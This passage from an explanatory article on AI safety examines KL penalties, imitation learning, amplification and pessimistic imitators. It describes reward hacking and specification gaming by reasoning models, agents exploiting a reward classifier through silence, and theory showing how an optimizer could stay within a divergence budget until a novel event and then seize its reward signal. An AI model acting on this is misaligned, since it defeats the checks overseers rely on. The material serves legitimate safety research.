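In a second experiment, the researchers drew up to 200 answers to a mathematics problem from one model and used four models to choose among them. When the weakest of the four supplied the answers, it received almost no weight in the choice, so only the sampling tied the chosen answer to the reference. As with best-of-N, 200 draws could raise the rate of a one-in-a-million harm to at most one in 5,000 answers.

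### What developers do now

The KL penalty was standard in training on human preferences, but many recent recipes for reasoning models drop it. These models learn from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo left the penalty out in 2025 so that their models could move further from the original, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. *BFS-PO* (2026) describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also removes the penalty. DAPO keeps only a limit on each update, which doesn't prevent drift over many updates.

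Some projects give purely practical reasons for dropping the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because the two graphics processors used for training couldn't hold both the model and a reference copy in memory. Liu and colleagues left it out because it hadn't improved performance. These reasons don't concern rare harms, which a penalty could still limit even if it doesn't improve average performance.

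Some recipes keep the penalty, but the way they compute it can change what it does. *iGRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, uses a common estimate of the KL divergence. For each token the model writes, let ρ be the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. The penalty is

ρ − ln ρ − 1.

This equals KL(policy‖reference) on average over the policy's own tokens. But training depends on the gradient of the penalty, which pulls each sampled token back with strength β(1 − ρ). For a token that is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, the pull is 0.999β. The true gradient of KL(policy‖reference) would pull with strength β ln 1,000, or about 6.9β.

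When the tokens come from the current policy, the average of these weaker pulls is exactly the gradient of KL(reference‖policy). This is forward KL, which hardly penalizes a policy for adding a new harm. A developer can therefore monitor reverse KL while training in effect penalizes forward KL.

Reasoning training seems to make models more inclined to exploit flaws in their tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight tasks in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the file containing the article to summarize is empty, and the model can invent a summary instead of reporting the problem. In another, one of the tests for a program passes only if the program gives a wrong answer.

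One study compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others.

This comparison doesn't test KL penalties, because the pairs differ in their data and training methods, and the researchers didn't train any of the models both with and without a penalty. Part of the increase may also come from greater ability, since some of the untrained models made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat.

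## Is imitating people safe, and how far can it go?

Imitation is the limiting case of staying close to a reference. Because the allowed distance is zero and there is no proxy reward to hack, exact imitation kept its guarantee in Carey's analysis even when hidden effects had no limits. An exact imitator of careful people would cause harm as rarely per decision as they do. But no real imitator is exact, and even an exact one may face circumstances that the people it copies never faced.

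### What a perfect imitator inherits

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as the person. His example is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An optimizer rewarded for solving the cube might produce a program with such an extra function, while an exact imitator of an honest programmer would do so only as often as the programmer would.

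*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced imitator of people could cause human extinction, and rejects all of them. It argues that an imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell from a person, because no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. Training it to imitate people well, the paper concludes, therefore makes that outcome less likely.

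One of the six arguments is that a network might contain a planner with its own goals. To avoid being changed by training, the planner would let the network imitate people until training ended, then act on its goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a planner wouldn't make the network more accurate. Its only useful role during training would be to approve the output of the part that imitates people, so training would tend to replace the planner with something more useful. They don't present this argument as conclusive.

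History is weak evidence of how many people would take control of humanity if they could, because nobody has ever been able to. The same problem applies to less extreme kinds of power. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of imitating people, worries that people are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case their imitations wouldn't be either.

Running an imitation faster and in many copies also makes serious mistakes more frequent. Suppose a person makes 100 decisions a day and a serious mistake once in a million decisions, or about once in 27 years. A thousand exact copies running 100 times as fast would make ten million decisions and about ten serious mistakes a day. The copies would also have the same blind spots, whereas a thousand different people can often catch each other's errors.

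The safety of an inexact imitation also depends on how it differs from the person. Yudkowsky would still trust an imitator that differed from a careful person only in being slightly less intelligent. An imitator that people merely can't distinguish from a person offers far less protection, because it could differ in any way that people fail to notice. Similarity in the raw output may not help much either, since a small change to a program can add a hidden function.

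### How small errors grow

The simplest way to build an imitator is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator visits. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it somewhere with no demonstrations, and it does everything wrong from then on. A first mistake at step t then spoils the remaining T − t + 1 steps of a task with T steps. When εT is small, the expected number of spoiled steps is about

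Σ ε(T − t + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that such errors compound. They proved that if each step costs between 0 and 1, the clone's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². The table uses ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Spoiled steps if the clone recovers at once | Spoiled steps if it never recovers | Chance of at least one mistake |
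|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 63% |

The last column may matter most for safety. After a mistake, the clone may be in a situation the demonstrator never entered, where designers can infer nothing from the demonstrator's good safety record. Even if the demonstrator never causes a certain accident, the clone could cause it in 9.5% of 100-step tasks.

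Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduce this growth with a method called DAgger. They train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations, let it act, and ask the demonstrator what to do in each situation the policy reaches. They add these answers to the data, train again and repeat, so the final policy has learned how to respond after its own mistakes.

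If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most

uTε,

where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. For a driver who drifts slightly out of lane, u might be 5. Over 1,000 steps with ε = 0.001, the extra cost is then at most 5. If the mistake is driving off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms that querying the demonstrator can't improve on cloning in the worst case. Querying also requires the learner to make its mistakes somewhere, so dangerous tasks need a simulator or a person ready to take over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study imitators that ask for help when they are uncertain.

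Quadratic growth isn't inevitable, however. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning that maximizes the log probability of the demonstrator's actions. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and one set of parameters governs every step, the chance of ever departing from the demonstrator during a task needn't grow with the task's length. A departure can spoil at most all T steps of the task, so the loss grows only in proportion to T. A task ten times as long then needs ten times as many demonstrations to keep the total loss constant, not a hundred times.

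But people don't always act the same way, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the demonstrator's behavior varies. Their main results also assume that the network can represent the demonstrator exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in physical control, with continuous actions such as steering angles, the error of common imitation methods can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and longer demonstrations don't help. An error that grows by 10% per step is about 13,800 times as large after 100 steps.

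Language-model agents face the same problem when an early mistake in a long task leads them away from anything in their training data. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software bugs by imitating a larger one. Either the student or the teacher acted at each turn, with the student acting more often as training went on, and the teacher supplied the correct response every time. On a benchmark of real bugs, the 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% and the 8-billion-parameter student 29.8%. The best alternative, which also trained students in situations they had reached themselves, solved 23.4% and 26.2%, and plain imitation did worse. Using people instead of a model to respond at every turn would be far more expensive.

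### When the machine can't do what the person does

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do and does it. It is appealing because it never does anything the user wouldn't do. The user can supply examples by operating the machine by remote control, so that their actions have the same format as the machine's.

Imitating a person can be unsafe when the robot can't do everything the person does. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks that slowly, so KL(robot‖person) is infinite if the robot ever stacks the blocks. If it knocks them over every time, the divergence is only ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats. Minimizing the divergence therefore makes the robot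 always knock the blocks over, 20 times as often as the person does. If knocking them over were dangerous, this would make the robot as dangerous as possible.

The user could instead demonstrate the task in a way the machine can copy. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano turns this into a game with an evaluator, a second AI that guesses whether the user or the machine produced each attempt. The user and the machine each try to look like the other, but only the user must also complete the task every time. In the block example, the user would learn to stack slowly so that the machine could match them.

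This game doesn't reward the machine for results in the world, which makes carefully engineered harm less likely. But the machine learns only what both players can do in the same way. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine won't learn to move at all. Christiano therefore expects to need another method to build up its ability.

Copying someone exactly can also take more ability than outperforming them. For example, Yudkowsky argues that it is harder to build a Go program whose games a scholar would mistake for the master Shuusaku's than one that could beat him. A machine that could pass for a person in every respect might already be more capable than any person.

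### Amplification and distillation

Christiano proposes going further by imitating a person who has help. Amplification gives the person several copies of the current imitator as assistants. Distillation then trains a new imitator to match what the person and assistants produce together. Repeating the two steps should make the system more capable without giving it a score to maximize.

Suppose a safety inspector can, in an hour, find the hazards described in 50 pages of records. Developers train an imitator, A₀, which does the same in seconds. They then give the inspector 500 pages. The inspector divides them into ten parts, gives each to a copy of A₀ and spends an hour combining the answers. After recording many such sessions, the developers train A₁ to go straight from 500 pages to the final answer. In the next round, the inspector works with ten copies of A₁ and can cover 5,000 pages.

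Errors can grow just as quickly. Suppose each round of training adds a 0.01% chance of a serious error, and any wrong answer from an assistant spoils the final answer. The error rate of the imitator Aₖ is then at most

pₖ = 0.01% + 10pₖ₋₁.

The error rate rises from 0.01% for A₀ to 0.11% for A₁, 1.11% for A₂ and 11.11% for A₃. If the inspector catches 95% of the assistants' errors, one in twenty gets through, so the 10 in the formula becomes 0.5 and the error rate never exceeds 0.02%. In this simple model, errors stay under control only if the number of assistants multiplied by the share of their errors that the inspector misses is below one. With ten assistants, the inspector has to catch more than 90% of errors. The inspector may be able to do that for errors like a misread page, but not for answers that the inspector can't check.

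Some dangers are also visible only to someone who sees the whole document. If a valve setting on page 40 is dangerous because of a pipe described on page 4,000, every assistant could do its part correctly and the inspector could still miss the hazard. Yudkowsky makes the more general objection that a system of trustworthy parts need not be trustworthy. Suppose thousands of good people each carry out a few steps of a program that none of them understands. Their goodness can't influence what the program does, because none of them can tell whether it is doing good or harm.

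Christiano agrees that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole, but argues that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization and doesn't just appear when parts combine. The aim is to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization and combine them without introducing any. Whether this is possible depends on whether people can divide difficult thinking into pieces they understand. Christiano suggests settling the question by experiment. In OpenAI's description of the method, Christiano and Amodei called their tests preliminary.

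The method of distillation also matters, because if developers reward A₁ for answers that the inspector rates highly, instead of training it to imitate, the ratings become a proxy reward that A₁ can hack. Christiano considers perfect imitation implausible and doesn't rely on it. He plans for a more capable overseer, built by amplification, to examine how the new system reaches its decisions and look for situations in which it might behave badly. That could work, but developers would lose the simple argument that the system does only what a person would do.

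### Asking a model what people would write

A language model trained to predict text can already imitate many people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes using this ability by describing a situation and asking the model what people in it would write. To get research on AI safety, for example, a user might describe a world in which capable researchers have worked on the problem for years, then ask the model to predict a paper they would write.

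The description has to make good work likely. When prompted with only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. It at least appeared to attempt one when the prompt presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center.

As with a quantilizer, conditioning on something that has probability s under the model makes any text at most 1/s times as likely as before. The model therefore stays close to its reference when asked for what people often write, but can depart far from it when asked for something extraordinary. Hubinger and colleagues identify text written by another AI as the main danger. An exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. A request for brilliant research could likewise lead a model to predict what an AI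 would write, including one that is trying to manipulate the reader. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a person who was trying to act as a malicious superintelligence would.

Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a malicious AI exists and could produce whatever the user asks for. The probability that such an AI wrote the text then depends on how likely people were to write it.

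| Chance that people would write the text | Chance that the malicious AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 91% |

Users could describe a world where advanced AI is less likely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This lowers the chance that someone builds a malicious AI later, but not the chance that one already exists and has faked the evidence. Training only on older text lowers the latter too, but excludes much useful data. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, so that the model learns to predict only human authors. They would probably miss some, however, and a malicious AI could persuade people to write text that served its goals.

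Another remedy is to divide the work into modest requests and run them separately. But if each run independently has a probability p of producing a malicious AI's text, users should expect to see such text after about 1/p runs. They also can't safely feed the results of one run into the next, because a year's research that appears overnight is much less likely to be human work than research that appears over a year. This makes the approach hard to combine with amplification, which feeds AI output back into the system in every round.

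The most dependable remedy is to ask the model for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly unlikely descriptions and stopping when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without benefit. The approach also assumes that the model is a predictor. The researchers are unsure whether that remains true after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and heavy training on reasoning tasks makes it more doubtful.

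### Speed or better judgement?

A common objection to imitating people is that it makes work faster but doesn't improve judgement. A thousand copies of an engineer, each running 100 times as fast, could do 100,000 years of engineering in a year, but every copy would have the original engineer's limitations.

Speed can produce better answers when people can recognise them. Suppose an engineer has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt and can always tell when a solution works. The chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is 99.3%. If the engineer can't tell which solutions work, the chance of choosing a working one from the 500 attempts is still 1%.

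Choosing among attempts also moves the output away from the reference distribution, while the appeal of imitation was that it stayed at zero distance. The choice is best-of-N with the engineer's opinion as the proxy reward, so a harmful design that looks good to the engineer can become up to 500 times as common as it would be in a single attempt.

More time to think may improve judgement without any such selection. Christiano concedes that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky accepts that a civilization of long-lived, careful people could achieve a lot, but doubts that this carries over to workers who each last one day. If those workers had below-average intelligence, they might never invent the wheel. The history of science gives Christiano's view some support, since people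 can now solve problems that nobody could 300 years ago, mainly because they inherited knowledge and tools. But much of that knowledge came from experiments, which don't go faster just because the researchers think faster.

Hubinger and colleagues don't expect careful conditioning to work safely beyond roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They hope it will be enough to help researchers align the next, more powerful systems, which would need a different method.

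## What if the reference is only a learned model of the people we trust?

In practice, an optimizer usually stays close to a learned model of careful people, not to the people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen and colleagues) finds that in new situations a KL limit may do very little to keep the optimizer close to the people, and that training the model on more data barely helps.

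The problem comes from putting an optimizer on top of the model. Cohen and Hutter think imitation alone is probably safe. Sampling from the model produces odd behaviours only as often as the model predicts them, but an optimizer searches for the ones that score well on its objective.

### Two small distances and an infinite one

KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that if one town is a kilometre from a second, and the second is a kilometre from a third, then the first and third are at most two kilometres apart.

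Suppose some people always place a coin tails up, and a model of them gives heads a probability of 0.5%. KL(people‖model) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it gives some probability to heads, which they never choose. If heads earned a reward, an optimizer allowed a KL divergence of up to 0.01 nats from the model could raise the probability of heads to about 1.8%.

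In a situation that keeps repeating, more data does help. After n tails in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of 1/(n + 2). Making heads certain then requires a KL divergence of ln(n + 2) nats, which is 6.9 after a thousand tails and 13.8 after a million. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns situations that have never occurred, where the required divergence grows far more slowly.

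### The theorem on novel situations

The imitator in the theorem is an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction. It uses every computer program that might describe how the people choose their actions. A program ℓ bits long has a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs start with more weight. Each time the people act, the imitator multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program gave to that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

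An event E is anything a program can recognise in the history so far, such as the arrival of 1 January 2030. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises it. K(U) is the same for the proxy reward U. Let v be any level of expected proxy reward below the highest the agent could achieve. The theorem holds that when E happens for the first time, some policy earns more than v and satisfies

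KL(policy‖model) ≤ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × h) bits.

Here h is the probability that the model gave to the whole history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for a search and a few "if" statements. (The theorem as printed has a looser conversion from bits to nats than its proof supports.)

K(U) is small if the proxy simply adds up rewards. The last term is there because the search needs a way to test whether a policy is good enough. Since v can be any level below the maximum, one can choose it so that v × h is a power of two. Even if the exponent is a billion, writing it down takes only 30 bits or so, and a few more bits are enough to set v close to the maximum.

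The bound doesn't depend on how careful the people were. Cohen and colleagues consider a case where the only way to permanently earn nearly the maximum reward is to do something unsafe, such as seizing control of the reward signal. A KL budget larger than the sum on the right can't prevent the unsafe act, even if the people would never do it.

Nobody knows how large the sum is for a real system. If it were 100 bits, the policy would need 69 nats. A total budget of 20 nats would still give some protection, but an allowance of 0.01 nats per token would reach 69 nats after about 6,900 tokens.

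### Why the imitator can't rule the behaviour out

Suppose a factory's managers would never disconnect the safety systems, and an imitator has watched them until the end of 2029. Program A predicts their behavior correctly. Program B makes the same predictions as A until 1 January 2030, and from then on predicts that the managers will do whatever saves the most money.

B needs extra code to check the date, define the savings and search for the best plan. If that code takes Δ more bits, B starts with 2^(−Δ) times A's weight. Until 2030 the two programs make the same predictions, so every observation changes their weights by the same factor. More data from before 2030 therefore can't make A more credible relative to B.

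Every other program has a variant like B. Together, these variants hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight when the date arrives. If π is the money-saving policy that they all predict, then for every sequence of actions from that day on,

model's probability ≥ 2^(−Δ) × π's probability.

The log ratio is at most Δ bits for each sequence, so its average, the KL divergence, is at most Δ bits too. For an agent following π, most of this divergence accumulates at the start. Once the agent has acted like B for a while, the imitator assigns high probability to more of the same behavior, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence.

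The agent can wait for any simple event that hasn't happened before, not just a particular date. Until then, it can copy the model exactly and save all of its allowed divergence for later.

A ratio bound over the whole sequence gives much better protection than a KL budget. If the model gives the switch a probability of exactly 2^(−100), a KL budget of 69.3 nats lets the optimizer make it certain, and a budget of 20 nats lets it happen about 30% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise the probability only to 10 × 2^(−100). But a ratio bound doesn't remove the model's ordinary errors. In the coin example, the same quantilizer could show heads 5% of the time, though the people never do.

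### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem. As the record grows, the only change is that more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next first-time event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to someone in the last month with the simplest new thing that happened in their second month of life.

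The complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened provably grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses only the time step, since reaching step T is always a new event and some very large values of T have very short descriptions.

The agent doesn't need to wait the absurdly long time that the proof allows. Whenever its running time doubles, it passes a step whose number is a power of two. A program can describe step 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, by containing just the number 40, which takes between five and six bits. For step 2¹⁰, about a thousand, the number 10 takes between three and four. A billion times more experience therefore increases the information needed for this kind of event by only about two bits, or 1.4 nats. With the repeated coin, the increase would be about 21 nats.

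Solomonoff induction can't run on any computer, and a trained network may not give programs like B anything like these weights. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failures are a warning about systems that become more careful and open-minded. They also point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This is evidence that new situations will keep arising, but not that a network would predict that people will become reward maximizers in them.

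### The silent teacher

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues looked for part of this pattern in a language model. Their agent played a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference for the teacher's lines. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and these ratings were the agent's reward. Each chat lasted 256 tokens.

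The researchers trained three agents with a total KL budget of 20 nats per chat and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student usually is too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral rating of 0.5. Empty exchanges use very few tokens, so many fit in a chat. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget in the first few exchanges to establish the silence, and needed little more to maintain it. They also switched from double to single spacing, which again used budget mostly at the start and made room for still more empty replies. The 10-nat agents had too small a budget to change the spacing and were silent less consistently.

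GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair, with margins of error of two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% | 14.3% |

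So a larger budget made the teaching simpler and worse. Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agents moved further from real teachers than from the model. With a divergence of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that would otherwise happen in about one chat in 22,000, and they doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. They are judging what the training data contains rather than measuring it. Their argument is also strongest for an agent that is silent in nearly every chat. If an agent were silent in only half of its chats, its divergence from real teachers would exceed 10 nats only if fewer than about one in two billion real teachers behaved this way.

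The researchers then retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, because more of the chat came after the switch. The smaller allowance per token therefore did not make the teaching more normal. A 20-nat agent in a long chat has the same allowance per token as a 10-nat agent in a short one, yet it was silent more often. This is direct evidence that developers should set a KL limit for the whole episode.

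The experiment shows that an optimizer can redirect a predictive model into a simple pattern that the people behind the data would rarely follow, while diverging only slightly from the original model. It doesn't test the theory's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they are optimal. Silence is simple and probably earns close to the maximum, but it would be just as simple if the classifier gave it a low score. The agents also didn't wait for a first-time event.

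On LessWrong, a reader of Cohen and colleagues compares this to adversarial images, which fool a classifier through changes too small for people to notice. The reader suggests checking whether a conversation looks normal at several scales, for instance by also scoring a summary. A summary such as "the teacher never spoke" might look odd even when each blank line looks likely. Nobody in the discussion had tested the idea.

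### A pessimistic reference

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference so that it never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. They take the design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), which describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the people. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

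The table shows an invented case with three equally plausible models of the factory's managers.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate the tariff | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Replace old lamps | 40% | 50% | 44% | 44.7% | 40% |
| Disconnect the safety systems | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 0% | 10% |

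An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models' predictions, which leaves a 0.3% probability for an optimizer to amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives an action zero probability if even one plausible model does, so here it leaves nothing to amplify.

The imitator ranks the candidate models by weight and keeps a model as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models and makes the imitator more cautious. If the correct model of the people is among the candidates and starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w.

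While the correct model stays on the list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Every log ratio measured from the imitator is then at least as large as the one measured from the people, so

KL(policy‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy‖people).

So any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people, and if the people never do something, a policy within any finite budget never does it either. By the same reasoning, a ratio bound relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people.

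This makes up for the learned model's errors, but it doesn't make KL any better at limiting harms that people rarely cause. The strong protection covers only things that people never do.

An optimizer anchored to this imitator must also be free to ask for help. In the factory example, the two permitted actions have a combined probability of 90%, so a policy that always acts diverges from the imitator by at least −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats per decision. A hundred such decisions would use up a 10-nat budget before the optimizer had improved anything. If the imitator gave every action zero probability, any policy that acts would have infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the agent no reward for unfinished tasks, so that it acts whenever the budget allows.

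### How often the imitator asks for help

According to a theorem in the 2022 paper, if θₜ is the probability that the imitator asks for help at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is finite. The imitator must therefore ask less and less often, though it may never stop completely. For example, with a probability of 1/√t, which the theorem allows, it would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and about 20,000 times in the first hundred million. The theorem covers the imitator acting alone, and the paper contains no such proof for an optimizer anchored to the imitator.

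Cohen and colleagues illustrate the design with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The agent makes four yes-or-no choices for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator considers about half a million models of how the agent chooses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients needed a recommendation on about three steps in eight, and the imitator asked for help on about 4% of those steps.

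The proved limit is nowhere near this good. It is

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. If all the travel-agent models start with equal weight, this comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. A separate theorem bounds the chance that the imitator causes an event that would be unlikely if people acted throughout, but it is just as loose. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and a thousand steps, it provides no information unless people would cause the event with a probability below about e^(−800,000). The theorems prove that safe imitation of this kind is possible in principle, but they can't tell a developer how many questions to expect.

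When michaelcohen (2021) presented the imitator on the Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano raised the question of how often it would have to ask the person what to do. His hard case has N decisions and N equally likely models of the person, only one of them correct. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model objects to the correct action. The models therefore disagree on every decision, and the imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the correct model, and w could be extremely small for models as large as a trillion bits.

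Cohen accepted the mathematics but found the case implausible, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and drop out quickly. Kosoy sketched a cheaper rule for choices between two actions. Let δ be a lower limit on the correct model's weight and ε an upper limit on the total weight of malicious models. The imitator acts alone if the models favouring one action outweigh those favouring the other by more than ε, or if nothing favours the other. The number of questions is then roughly

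log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = one in a million, that is about a thousand questions. Christiano agreed that this solved the problem for a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, but thought that ε/δ could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, since a malicious model only 100 bits shorter than the correct one would be enough. Cohen expected the malicious model to be longer, because it has to predict what the person would do and also determine when to deviate. Christiano replied that a part of a program isn't always simpler to specify than the whole. They didn't settle which model would be shorter, and the practicality of the approach depends heavily on the answer.

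### Versions that could run

The pessimistic imitator has to track every plausible model of a person, and nobody knows how to do this for a language model. A small set of separately trained networks might approximate all of these candidate models. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers every important candidate. The guarantee also fails if none of the candidate models is correct, which is the realistic case.

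*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that needs only a few existing models. The user assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and computes its probability under all k. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R responses in a row, it declines to answer.

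The combined system's probability of harm is then at most R times the average for the s safest models. If two of three models each do harm once in a million responses and R = 4, the combined system does harm at most four times in a million, whatever the third model does. This is a ratio bound relative to the safe models, and it requires no definition of harm.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which produced images containing a hidden, fictitious credit card number. The method never returned one of those images. It declined 37% of the prompts at R = 1 and none at R = 4. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, and the researchers made the compromised source unusually easy to detect. Long texts are a bigger obstacle, because even harmless language models may share so little probability on them that the method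 would nearly always decline.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, replace the list of models with a measure of similarity between situations. Their agent asks a mentor when its situation is too unlike those it knows. They prove that both how often the agent asks and its average shortfall from the mentor's performance tend to zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. But the total shortfall after T steps can grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per step after a million steps is about 0.03 for n = 1 and 0.53 for n = 10, and situations in ordinary life have far more than ten dimensions.

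### Turning novelty into a warning

In the theorem on novel situations, the optimizer can exploit an event that has never happened before. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same mathematics to make the agent stop. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows rewards as low as −L, for some very large L. After a new event, the agent can't rule out a program that matches all its experience so far and then predicts a reward of −L forever. If that program has a probability of one in a million and L is at least two million, the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below, and a trusted mentor takes over.

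Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent's own optimizing never causes event E before a mentor has. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance, as long as each has a short description and the mentors never cause it. But each additional bit in the description doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent hand over control more often.

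The agent also performs nearly as well as its best mentor in the long run, because it regularly lets a mentor act and learns from the results. Under the schedule in the proof, mentors act less and less often, but the decline is slow. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, mentors still act about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 4% of the time around the trillionth. The agent isn't computable, and it might build a successor that lacks these restraints and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

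The design also blocks good novelty. If no mentor could cure a certain disease, the agent may be unable to cure it too. Readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* similarly complained that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One of them argued that people can judge results far outside their experience, such as a won chess game or a cure for malaria, even when they would not have taken the steps that led there. Cohen and colleagues accept the limit and aim for systems that are moderately better than people and not catastrophic.

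Applying the caution to the proxy reward instead would leave the optimizer freer to move away from the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overestimating responses. The language model did better with this reward model when there was no KL penalty, even though it moved a long way from its reference, whereas a penalty greatly improved the results with an ordinary reward model. These results measure how often people or judges would prefer the language model's answers, and a reward model that is cautious on average could still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

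## How do the reference's own flaws pass into the anchored system?

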